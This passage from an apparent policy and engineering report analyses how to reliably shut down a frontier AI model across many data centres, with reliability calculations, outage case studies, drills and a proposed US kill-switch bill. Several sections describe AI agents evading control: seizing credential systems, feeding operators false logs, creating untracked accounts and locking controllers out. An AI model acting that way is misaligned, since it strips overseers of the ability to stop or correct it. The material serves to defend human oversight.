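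The Codex plan may not move any model weights out of OpenAI. Tech Jack Solutions points out that OpenAI and Dell did not disclose the architecture when they announced the plan in May, so the agent's software could run at the customer's site while the model stays at OpenAI.

### The chance that every site stops

Suppose a model runs at 50 sites, and a stop has a 99% chance of working at each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 stop is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. There is a 31% chance that exactly one site keeps running and a 9% chance that two or more do.

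One remedy is to make the shutdown mechanism at each site more reliable. For all 50 sites to stop together in 99% of shutdowns, each site's mechanism can fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 tests without a failure, or nearly six years of testing every site once a week.

Adding a second, independent mechanism at each site is easier. If each mechanism works 99% of the time, both fail at a given site once in 10,000 attempts, and the chance that all 50 sites stop rises to 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.995. About 300 successful tests of each mechanism are enough to support the 99% figure, and testing both weekly at all 50 sites would produce that many in six weeks.

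However, those tests provide little evidence about whether the mechanisms fail independently. Suppose the software stop and the remotely controlled breaker at each site require staff to log in through the same credential system. If that system causes every failure, the breaker fails whenever the software stop does, and the chance returns to 61%.

| How failures are related | Chance that all 50 sites stop |
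|---|---|
| One mechanism | 61% |
| Two mechanisms, fully independent | 99.5% |
| Two mechanisms, with a tenth of each one's failures shared at the site | 95% |
| Two mechanisms, with half of each one's failures shared at the site | 78% |
| Two mechanisms, with all failures shared at the site | 61% |
| Two otherwise independent mechanisms that rely on one worldwide credential system, which fails 5% of the time | 94.5% |

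Despite the good result in the last row, a failure of the credential system leaves all 50 sites running instead of one. The 5% chance of failure also applies only under ordinary conditions. If people are stopping a model *because* its agents have taken over the credential system, the chance that the system fails to stop it is close to 100%, and the extra mechanism adds almost nothing.

If a single control plane manages every site, its failure can leave the model running everywhere. Under normal conditions, it may still do better than 50 separate ones. If each shutdown command works 99% of the time, a single command stops all 50 sites 99% of the time, while 50 independent commands all succeed only about 60% of the time. A single control plane is therefore fine for routine retirements, but an emergency plan also needs a way to shut down the model at each site without it.

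### The June order across several companies

The US order of June 2026 concerned only access, but it shows roughly how long a stop takes to pass from one company to the next. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (21:21 UTC) on 12 June.

Anthropic's suspension notice appeared at 00:50 UTC (IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and Amazon's followed at 01:26. According to a copy of Amazon's notice, Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions (Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). At 03:04 the software company Notion announced that it had disabled Fable 5 in its product (Pingoru, *Notion incident*, 2026).

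The notices came about three and a half, four, and nearly six hours after the order. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), from the newsletter The State of AI, says that Amazon's, Microsoft's and GitHub's services all lost the model at once. Both accounts may be right, since companies often post notices after the event.

The case is some evidence that a developer can get a partner to act everywhere within hours by asking. But Amazon had a public government order to go on, and the request came from a well-known customer. A partner might take longer to act on a request made at 3 a.m. because of a suspicion about the model.

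### Why halted replicas come back

A well-run online service should survive the loss of any machine, building or region without human intervention. Its software therefore treats missing replicas as failures and replaces them automatically. The following example is inferred from how such software normally behaves, not from a test.

1. Staff delete the model's 20 replicas at one site. The control plane still has an instruction to keep 20 running, so it starts 20 more.
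2. Staff delete the instruction too. Another program regularly compares the site with a stored description of how it should look, finds the instruction missing and puts it back.
3. Staff correct the stored description. Meanwhile the global router has noticed that the site is not answering and has moved its users to other sites, where the control planes add replicas to meet the demand.
4. The next day an engineer, who may not know about the stop, restores the site from a backup made before it. The old description returns, and the model starts again.

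Every program in this example worked correctly. Stopping sites one at a time makes matters worse, because each stop sends more work to the sites that remain. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) advertises this kind of routing as a way to handle sudden bursts of traffic, since customers can send requests to any supported commercial region.

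Agents can also restart after a shutdown. Microsoft is testing a feature that keeps an agent's sandbox running and lets it resume from saved progress after a failure, and is previewing "routines", which start agents on a timer without a user's request. That software would treat a shutdown as a failure. If the model returns a week later, thousands of half-finished tasks might resume within minutes, including the one that caused the shutdown.

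Other agents carry on with a different model. In June, Notion switched customers' agents from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. This spared customers an interruption and was a sensible response to an order about one model. But if the concern had been a task that an agent was in the middle of, the switch would have let a weaker model continue it.

### An inventory and a ban that lasts

People could more easily stop a model that repair software keeps restarting if they had a live inventory of where it runs and a durable list of the versions that nobody may start.

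The inventory has to be live because the regions where a model runs can change without warning. AWS notes in *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* that the regions behind a global service can change as AWS adds more. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that a single release expanded Microsoft's model router, which chooses a model for each request, from two regions to 28. A stop plan that listed only the original two regions would have missed the other 26.

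For each replica, the inventory should list the hash of its weights, its site and operator, its state (running, sleeping or preloaded) and the time of its last report. If a replica stops reporting, its entry should change to "unknown", never to "stopped".

An inventory compiled only from control planes will miss replicas that a control plane doesn't track or that an intruder has hidden. Counting chips is a useful check. If a site has 10,000 accelerators and the inventory accounts for 9,960, the other 40 could hold five replicas of a model that runs on eight accelerators.

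To prevent restarts, each control plane checks the list of forbidden versions before loading any model and refuses if the model's hash is on it. Distributed databases have a similar problem with deleted data, because a server that was offline during the deletion may later copy the data back to the others. To prevent this, they record the deletion with a marker called a tombstone. In Cassandra, tombstones last ten days by default, and a server that returns after that can bring the deleted data back. A ban on a model should therefore have no expiry date.

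Several other details matter:

- The list needs signatures from the people who can authorise a restart, and a version number that only goes up, so that nobody can replace it with an older copy.
- Each site needs its own copy, because the network may be down during a stop. If that copy is more than, say, an hour old, the control plane should load nothing until it gets a fresh one.
- The list must be outside the ordinary backups. Otherwise, restoring Monday's backup on Tuesday would also restore Monday's list, without the ban.
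- The ban has to cover every model derived from the forbidden one, including fine-tuned versions.

A list of permitted versions would be stricter than a list of forbidden ones, because an unregistered altered copy would fail the check. But it would hinder researchers who produce new versions every day. A reasonable compromise is to use a permitted list at sites that serve customers and a forbidden list on research clusters.

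Staff should issue the ban, confirm that every site has it, and only then halt the replicas. In an emergency, they can issue the ban and halt the replicas at the same time, then halt any that restarted before the ban reached their site. The ban alone doesn't halt running replicas, and it doesn't affect a stolen copy, because the thief's control plane won't check it.

People can also use the same list to bring a model back into service. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) set out a plan to restore the model first on the company's own platforms and then on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. People could lift a ban in the same way, one operator at a time.

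### Choosing where and how to serve

The table compares five arrangements by the usual measures. Most of it is reasoning.

| Arrangement | Reach | Stop time | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model at 5 sites, smaller models elsewhere | Every copy of the strongest model, if none has leaked | Short, with few people to contact | 95% with the single mechanism that gave 61% for 50 sites | Slower answers far away, and more disruption when a site fails |
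| One operator | Everything that operator runs | As fast as one command | One captured account can defeat it | Dependence on one supplier |
| Several operators | Each can stop only its own replicas | As long as the slowest operator takes | No single account controls everything, but each operator is another chance of failure | More staff and more exercises |
| The same stop interface in every contract | Every operator that signs | A fixed maximum | Good if each operator builds and tests its own version | Negotiation and regular tests |
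| A model split between a core site and remote ones | Remote sites, through the core | Under a second once the core stops | Depends on how much of the model the core keeps | A strict limit on speed |

Keeping the strongest model at a few sites is probably the most valuable of these measures for an ordinary developer. The industry already does something similar in places, though probably because of the hardware. Google's preview for connected private installations, for example, covers Gemini Flash, its smaller and faster line. The shortage of electricity makes this approach difficult, because a company that needs ten gigawatts has to draw them from many places. The approach also makes each site larger, and cutting power to a multi-gigawatt site strains the grid more than cutting power to a smaller one.

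The choice between one operator and several is more evenly balanced. Anthropic depends on Amazon to stop the replicas on Bedrock, and its partners set their own retirement dates, so some may keep running a model that Anthropic has retired. But an agent that took over Anthropic's administrator accounts wouldn't thereby control Amazon's machines.

Contracts could reduce the disadvantages of having several partners. They would require each partner to accept the same signed message naming a set of files, halt every replica of those files within, say, 15 minutes, and report how many replicas it halted and how many it could not confirm. Each partner should write its own software for this, so that one bug doesn't affect them all. The developer's signing key should only be able to stop replicas, and restarting them should need separate approval. An attacker who stole the key could still use it to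 cause an outage.

### Splitting a model between sites

A developer can also make remote sites unable to run the model alone. In a 100-layer model, for example, a remote site could run the first 80 layers and send its intermediate results to a core site, which runs the last 20, picks the next token and sends it back. If the core stops, every remote site stalls at its next token, even if the site's operator has cut off contact or its breakers are stuck.

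This design slows generation, because the model can't start on a token until it has the previous one. If the round trip to the core takes 40 milliseconds, a stream can't exceed 25 tokens a second (1/0.04), however fast the chips are.

| Round trip | Greatest distance to the core by fibre | Most tokens a second | Time for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 100 | 8 minutes |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 25 | 33 minutes |
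| 160 ms | 16,000 km | 6 | 2 hours 13 minutes |

Computing time adds to this delay. If the chips take 10 milliseconds per token, the 40-millisecond case falls to 20 tokens a second. That is still faster than most people read, so a chatbot would be usable, but an agent that writes 50,000 tokens during a task would be very slow.

Engineers can recover some of the lost performance. The remote site can work on other users' requests while it waits, to keep its chips busy. It can also use a small model to guess the next several tokens, which the split model then checks in one pass. If the split model accepts an average of four tokens per round trip, the limit rises from 25 to 100 tokens a second.

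Network traffic is a less obvious difficulty. An intermediate result of 16,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, would take 32 kilobytes. If the site were limited to sending 100 gigabytes a day to slow down a theft of weights, it could send results for about 3 million tokens a day, and two continuous streams at 25 tokens a second would exceed that. An operator would have to give the link to the core a much higher limit and watch it closely.

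Splitting also reduces what a thief can take from a remote site. But someone with 80 of the 100 layers might train substitutes for the missing 20 at a small fraction of the cost of training the whole model. Keeping more layers at the core makes that harder, but it also moves more of the computation there, until the remote site contributes little. Splitting therefore suits a few sites that are fairly close to the core and that the developer has reason to distrust. This reasoning would need to be tested with real models before anyone relied on it.

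### A site abroad that does not answer

Suppose 49 of the 50 sites confirm that they have stopped, but the last, in another country, has not replied. Its staff may be asleep or without a working network, or their government may have told them not to cooperate. The site may also have been damaged in a war. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) mentions reports in April of attacks on data centres in the Persian Gulf linked to American cloud companies. The Amazon regions where Anthropic offers Claude include one in the United Arab Emirates. A damaged site could lose all contact and keep computing on backup power.

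Without the operator's help, the developer can stop sending users to the site and refuse to release keys for new replicas. If replicas need an hourly permission, as in the earlier example, the developer can withhold renewals, and the site should stop running the model within about 71 minutes unless somebody has tampered with the check. If the model is split, the developer can stop the core from responding.

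Without any of those arrangements, the developer needs somebody else's help. The cloud company's headquarters may be able to halt a foreign region remotely. The local utility can cut the grid supply and carriers can cut the fibres, but somebody in that country has to agree to act, and generators may keep the replicas running for days. Meanwhile, the inventory should record the site as running. If the developer can stop 49 of 50 equally sized sites, its reach is 98%, but users near the last one may still be able to use the model.

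An air-gapped installation is even harder to stop because, by design, no outside command can reach it. Its owner bought it partly to avoid depending on a foreign company and might refuse a permission to run that expires every hour. A monthly permission, carried in on a storage device, would be easier to accept. If it were not renewed, the model would stop within about a month, which is far too slow for an emergency but better than having no limit.

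It is best to plan for an unresponsive operator before the developer sends the weights. If a site's permission to run the model would not expire and only the site's own staff could halt it, the developer can send a smaller model instead.

### Data centres in orbit

No one can physically unplug a computer on a satellite in orbit. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its TPU chips on 1 October 2026. The satellite runs on solar power and will spend about a year in low orbit while Google studies how launch, radiation and heat affect the chips. Four chips are probably too few to run a leading model.

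Because heat escapes slowly in space, Google will run the chips for only 15 minutes at a time and then shut them down to cool. If each run needed new permission from the ground, the satellite would stop within about 15 minutes of people deciding to withhold permission. Google has not said that it will require this permission.

The time between ground contacts would limit how short a permission could be in such a scheme. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 95 minutes. If it could reach a ground station once per orbit, a permission would have to last at least 95 minutes, or 190 minutes to allow for one missed pass. Relay satellites could make shorter permissions possible, but the operator would then have to keep the relays working during an emergency.

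The larger constellations are only proposals, and Quiroz-Gutierrez lists launch costs and radiation among the obstacles. SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to 1 million satellites. At that scale, a stop that has to work on each satellite separately would be unreliable. If each satellite could run a model by itself and had a one-in-a-million chance of failing to stop, the chance that all of them stopped would be 37%. Spreading each replica over many satellites would help, because a single satellite that missed the order could not run the model by itself.

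## What a shutdown costs, and how to make it cheaper

Stopping the model at every site cuts off everyone who uses it, and some of them come to harm because they relied on it. Engineers then have to bring the replicas back. If the stop was a mistake, all of this was unnecessary, and people may hesitate longer before ordering another.

Lost revenue is the easiest cost to estimate. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue averaged about $126 million a day, or $5.3 million an hour, based on the figure in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026). Briefly stopping every Claude model would probably cost the company less than that in sales, because many customers pay by the month and some would do the work later.

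Stopping one model is cheaper still. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) forecast Anthropic's annualised revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion both before and after the June block, because the older Claude models kept running. But Anthropic had released the two blocked models only three days before the block, and losing a model that customers had relied on for a year would presumably cost more.

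The harm to people who depend on a service is harder to estimate, and many of them don't know they depend on it. When Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, people who phoned companies that use its call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that companies may have embedded a model in internal tools, agents and any system that passes prompts along. A customer has to find all of these to know what a shutdown would break.

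### Why a cheaper stop is safer

A manager who suspects a model must weigh a certain cost against an uncertain harm. A simple rule is to stop the model when

**p × H > C**

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm that stopping would avoid, and C is the cost of stopping. With $10 billion of harm at stake, a stop that costs $100 million is worthwhile once p exceeds 1%. If the stop costs $10 million, 0.1% is enough. The manager can then act on weaker evidence, which usually means acting earlier. OpenAI had such evidence about its agents for almost eight weeks in 2026.

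An unreliable stop raises the threshold, because H includes only harm that the stop would prevent. If the $100 million stop has a 61% chance of preventing the harm, the threshold probability rises to about 1.6%.

The rule compares stopping now with never stopping. In practice, operators can also wait an hour, which may bring better evidence or may give the model time to do the damage. The rule also needs a value for p, and nobody can reliably tell 0.1% from 1% for an event with so few precedents. Making stops cheaper also reduces the effect of this uncertainty. If one engineer estimates 0.1% and another 2%, they will disagree about a $100 million stop, but both should accept a $5 million one, which is justified at a probability of only 0.05%.

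The rule also leaves out who bears the harm. A developer that would bear only a tenth of it has $1 billion at stake instead of $10 billion, so the $100 million stop is worthwhile to the developer only if the probability of harm is at least 10%. Fines can narrow the gap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposed penalty of up to $20 million for each day that a company defies a shutdown order. That is about a sixth of Anthropic's daily revenue, so the fine alone might not persuade a company to comply if it stood to lose all its sales.

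### What outages show about recovery

Emergency shutdowns of large public models are too rare to study, so accidental outages are the best evidence about recovery.

| Outage | Duration | Spread | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 9–10 June 2025 | 15 h 24 min | Up to about 35% errors on ChatGPT | No emergency tool for reconnecting servers |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Up to about 2 h 40 min for the core fault, longer for some products | Worldwide | Restarting programs overloaded a database |
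| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | 14 h 32 min | One region, but 3,500 organisations | A backlog with no recovery procedure |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 25–26 March 2026 | 9 h 10 min | Anthropic's apps and API | Errors returned after a first fix |
| Google Cloud, Netherlands, 15–16 July 2026 | 14 h 55 min | Three services in one zone | Cooling failure |
| Google Cloud, London, 20 October 2026 | About 6 h | One zone | Loss of outside power |

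The OpenAI outage resembled an accidental network cut. A routine update removed the network routes from many GPU servers. Engineers had no emergency ("break-glass") tool for reconnecting the servers quickly, so they had to reinstall the system software.

Google's outage began with a policy change that contained blank fields. The change reached every region within seconds and crashed Service Control, the program that checks whether requests are within their limits. According to Google's report, which its customer Ventrata republished, engineers took less than 40 minutes to finish rolling out a switch that disabled the faulty code. But in the largest regions, the restarting programs all queried one database at once and overloaded it, so engineers had to slow the restart. Google's public status page was also down, which delayed its first notice by about an hour. GitLab, another customer, recorded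 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption.

The AWS outage is the most useful example for planning a restart. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to a fault that erased a database's network address. Engineers restored the address in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but full recovery took almost 12 more hours. The system that manages AWS's servers holds a lease on each one, and many leases had lapsed. It tried to renew them all at once, but new leases timed out before it could finish, so the queue kept growing. Staff had no procedure for this, and eventually limited incoming work and restarted the management machines selectively. Goodin (2025), in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*, cites more than 17 million user reports of disruption.

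Those leases did not control whether a server could run, so the virtual machines already running stayed healthy. If the leases had been expiring permissions that halt replicas, the servers with lapsed leases would have stopped, and the backlog would have kept some of them off for another three hours. An operator that adopts expiring permissions therefore needs to test whether its authoriser can renew every replica's permission at once. Adding a random delay to each renewal request would help.

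The shorter records contain less about recovery. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) copies Anthropic's status log for March. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) adds that Anthropic ended another disruption the next day by moving the work to healthy infrastructure, which would be impossible if a shutdown covered every site. Google Cloud attributes the July outage to cooling (Google Cloud, 2026) and the October outage to an external power disruption (Google Cloud, 2026). Backup power evidently did not keep every workload running during the October disruption.

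A planned stop should be easier to recover from than an outage, because staff know why the machines stopped and can save work, warn customers and prepare the restart beforehand. But it may last much longer, because somebody has to decide whether the model is safe to run again. The June block lasted nineteen days. Outages also tend to leave part of a service working, so they probably understate what users lose when a model is completely off.

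### Measures that lower the cost

Slowing the model down while people investigate is often the least disruptive response. An operator can cap each agent's actions per minute. An attack that takes ten hours at full speed would take 100 hours at a tenth of the speed, which gives people more time to respond. The cap does little against damage that takes only one action, such as publishing a password. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu says a proposed bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a model. Developers would need to engineer each of these capabilities separately.

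An operator can also disable a single ability, such as running code or opening web pages. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new filter that blocked the technique behind the government's order in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model refused basic questions in biology. For most customers, the filtered model was still far better than no model. But the filter did not exist on 12 June, so operators should build switches for the riskiest abilities before they need them.

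Critical users such as hospitals need a fallback, which might be an older model, a simple rule-based program or a human procedure. Exempting them from the shutdown would be easier, but it would leave replicas running that an agent might reach. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses keep a second model ready to take over. That model should probably come from another developer and run in another cloud, so that one order or outage doesn't disable both models. The second model's supplier also needs spare accelerators, because thousands of other customers may switch at once.

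The longer an AI system does a job, the fewer people remain who can take over. If software lets four nurses sort the emergency calls that once took ten, a hospital that shuts it down has to find six more trained people within minutes. The hospital can keep a rota of staff who still practise the work, or accept that calls will wait longer and decide beforehand which ones come first.

Customers lose less in a shutdown if agents save their work as they go. An agent that saves its progress every ten minutes loses at most ten minutes of work. The saved files should be stored outside the site and be accessible to investigators, and nothing should resume from them without a person's approval.

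Restarting in stages avoids the overloads that Google and AWS suffered. If 1,000 replicas return in groups of 50 every five minutes, the last group starts after 95 minutes. Staff can pause between groups if the storage system becomes overloaded or the suspicious behaviour reappears. Anthropic also restored access gradually in June and July. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after approval on 26 June, several days before the public regained Fable 5.

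*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) argues that organisations need a plan for a shutdown. A developer's contract could state that the model may become unavailable without notice, name the fallback, and require hospitals and other critical users to test theirs every year. A clause that only denies compensation shifts losses from the developer to its customers, and reduces the total only if they prepare.

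### Drills

The code and equipment for an emergency stop go unused in ordinary operation, and unused parts fail in unexpected ways. Google introduced its faulty code one region at a time, normally a sound precaution. But Willison (2025) quotes Google's admission that the part that failed never ran during that rollout, because nothing triggered it. The code crashed worldwide the first time it was triggered.

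Until someone tests a switch, there is no direct evidence of how often it fails. After ten successful tests in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 successful tests in a row.

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants have long worked with this problem. They call the chance that a safety system does not act when needed its "probability of failure on demand", and a shutdown without good cause a "spurious trip". A valve stuck open looks normal until someone tries to close it. If hidden faults like this appear at a rate of λ a year and staff test every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2, as long as λT is small. The table is based on the assumptions that hidden faults appear at a rate of one every 20 years, and that each test finds any fault and staff repair it at once.

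| Time between tests | Average chance that the stop fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.05% |
| One month | 0.2% |
| One year | 2.5% |
| Ten years | 21% |

The same equipment is 50 times less likely to fail when needed if staff test it weekly instead of yearly. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, groups them into levels by this probability. Level 1 covers 1–10%, level 2 covers 0.1–1%, and each higher level is ten times stricter. On this measure alone, yearly tests would put the equipment in level 1 and monthly tests in level 2.

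A plant can't halt production every week, so its engineers often close a valve only part of the way, to check that it moves. This finds some faults but doesn't prove that the valve will close completely. Halting one row of racks has the same limitation, since it may reveal a stuck breaker but not a stop message that fails to reach other countries. A reasonable programme for a large AI deployment would therefore combine frequent small tests with rare large ones:

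| How often | What to stop | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | A few replicas at each site, by command | They stay off until a person restarts them |
| Monthly | One row of racks, by opening its breakers | Every meter reads zero and no backup supply takes over |
| Quarterly | One whole site | Staff can do it without their usual accounts and messaging |
| Yearly | The whole model, everywhere, for an hour | Partners act in time, fallbacks work and the restart does not jam |

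Only the yearly drill tests everything the sites share. Shutting down all of Anthropic's models for the hour would cost up to about $5.3 million in sales, and the company could choose a quiet night and warn its customers. It is also better to discover forgotten routes to the model in a drill than in an emergency. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reported that some early users could still reach Mythos 5 after the June order, although the block was meant to cover everyone.

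After their outages, OpenAI said it was planning regular recovery drills, and AWS began building tests for the recovery of its lease system. Practising a deliberate shutdown would need the same staff and much of the same equipment as practising recovery, so it makes sense to do both together.

Plants also try to limit spurious trips, partly because staff are tempted to bypass a safety system that trips too often. An AI engineer might similarly lengthen permissions from an hour to a month after two needless halts. To limit spurious trips, plants commonly install three sensors and shut down when any two detect danger. If each sensor independently misses a real danger 1% of the time, the set misses it about 0.03% of the time, and one faulty sensor can't cause a trip by itself. An AI operator could use three monitors in this way, but a pressure sensor measures something with a known safe limit,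 and there is no equivalent measurement of whether a model is dangerous. Three monitors built on similar models may also make the same mistake.

### Mistakes, pressure and attackers

The most serious objection to making shutdowns less harmful is that people may then order them carelessly, officials may use them as threats, and the shutdown controls may be less well guarded against intruders.

If making shutdowns cheaper leads to more mistaken ones, each mistake also costs less. A $100 million mistake every ten years costs as much on average as a $10 million mistake every year, so if each mistake costs a tenth as much, there can be ten times as many before the total cost rises. Making a shutdown cheaper also doesn't have to make it easier to order. Fallbacks and staged restarts reduce the damage after someone gives the order, and the operator can keep the same strict safeguards on giving it.

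This answer works less well against political pressure, because officials who expect little lasting damage may be readier to order a stop. The June order shows how hard it can be to tell whether a stop was justified. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and later that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit at issue. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had "refused to fix" an easily resolved problem. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such orders could discourage research, and that developers may hesitate to release their next model. Keeping stops damaging would be a poor defence against unjustified orders, because it would deter justified ones just as much. Requiring written reasons and a prompt review after the stop would limit abuse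 without slowing the stop.

Whether to check an alarm before stopping a model depends on how much the stop would cost. Suppose a model could do $10 billion of damage evenly over ten hours, and there is a 1% chance that it has begun. Waiting ten minutes to check adds about $1.7 million of expected damage. If the check would expose half of all false alarms, it saves almost $50 million on average when a stop costs $100 million, so it is better to check first. When a stop costs $2 million, the check saves only about $1 million, so it is better to stop first and check afterwards.

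That calculation covers honest mistakes. An intruder could trigger an unguarded switch repeatedly, perhaps to extort money or to disrupt hospitals during another attack. Several safeguards would help, but some of them are too slow for a real emergency:

- **Capping automatic stops.** During the October outage, faulty health checks led AWS's software to take healthy equipment out of service, and AWS is now limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove. If a similar cap let monitoring software halt 10% of replicas an hour, a full stop would take ten hours. The cap should therefore bind software but not people.
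- **Sending the order region by region.** This would contain a mistake like Google's, but five stages ten minutes apart add 40 minutes to the stop time. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, also asks whether staging changes might cause new failures, because regions would temporarily hold different data. It suits drills and routine retirements better than emergencies.
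- **Confirming after the stop.** One duty officer can halt the whole model alone, and a second has an hour to decide whether to keep it off. If nobody answers, it stays off. This adds nothing to the stop time.

Confirming afterwards is probably the best of these options for an emergency. A false stop that the second officer catches within the hour would cost Anthropic at most about $5.3 million in sales, plus the cost of the restart. An intruder with one officer's credentials could still cause that loss, so the system should suspend an officer's credentials after one use. The intruder might also block the second officer's messages to prolong the outage, so staff need a separate way to reach each other and authorise the restart, and they should practise using it in the yearly drill.

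## Who can order a stop, and what proposed laws require

A duty officer can halt only the copies that the officer's own company controls. If a copy is running in somebody else's data centre, either the owner has to agree to stop it or a court or government has to order it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that, under current American law, neither federal nor state officials could cut an AI system's electricity quickly enough if the US government decided that the system had escaped its operator's control.

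### What American officials can do now

The Brown University paper arranges the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting the grid supply comes last because it is the least precise and the most expensive.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | Developer, or the firm running the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
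| 2 | Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre operators | They miss one path, or the legal power proves unsuitable |
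| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses machines abroad |

The paper's example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a model's weights and runs an altered version in a leased data centre as an agent for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks. It also creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list to revoke. The model's developer has no control over the firm's version, so it can't shut the agent down.

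That leaves the data-centre operator, who would be switching off a paying customer at a stranger's request and may well ask for a court order first. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route whenever private firms won't act voluntarily. In urgent cases, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours without hearing the other side. But somebody has to file the case, have a legal claim and name the right defendant, who may be hard to identify if nobody knows whose machines the agent is using.

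The paper identifies five ways that an order to cut power can fail. One is difficulty locating the hardware, and another is on-site backup power, as the Virginia events showed. There is also legal and institutional uncertainty about which official has the authority to give the order and which company has to obey it.

These failures may well occur together. If each of the six rungs failed independently 20% of the time, all six would fail in only about one in 16,000 emergencies. That calculation would not apply if a capable system caused several failures at once, which Colgan and colleagues argue it could do by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order the stop, or by taking over the computers that carry the order.

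The paper's conclusion is strongest for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In a national catastrophe, officials might cut the power first and argue about the law afterwards.

### Export controls as a substitute

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written three days after the order, called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order. Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court, so no judge has decided whether the order was lawful.

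Export law is an awkward basis for a shutdown because it governs who may receive a technology. It gives officials no obvious way to halt even a dangerous replica if it serves only Americans. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government relies on such blunt tools because it has no standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedies.

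### The AI Kill Switch Act as a specification

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July. It would give powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring certain companies to be able to:

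- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to do any of these. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), warn users and operators where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Mandatory verification is one of the bill's best features, because a company may wrongly believe it has stopped every copy.

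As a specification, though, the bill leaves most of the engineering to the Secretary's rules:

| Measure | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| Reach | The company's own covered technology, with no express duty on the owners of data centres, networks or power lines |
| Stop time | No limit |
| Reliability | No tests before an emergency and no maximum failure rate |
| Cost | The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and options such as slowing a model or moving work to a backup |

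The bill doesn't define "shut down", so a company could delete its replicas, leave automatic restart on and argue that it had complied. The bill also doesn't require a mechanism that works without the company's ordinary accounts and networks. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. A company whose only stop command needed those passwords might still satisfy the bill's wording.

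The Secretary could fix much of this by rule, for example by setting a maximum stop time and requiring yearly drills, but ninety days is very little time to write one. The Secretary would also publish voluntary shutdown standards, but these are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, so companies might have to comply three months before they see the guidance.

Another clause, which could weaken the bill in an emergency, exempts a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a fault that an engineer finds during a test. But if a stuck breaker kept a dangerous model running for a week after a shutdown order, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair the breaker. The Secretary should probably limit the exemption to faults that companies find and report before a shutdown order.

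Because of the duty to preserve telemetry, a company that expects to use its breakers has to send its records elsewhere continuously.

### Companies and incidents the bill would miss

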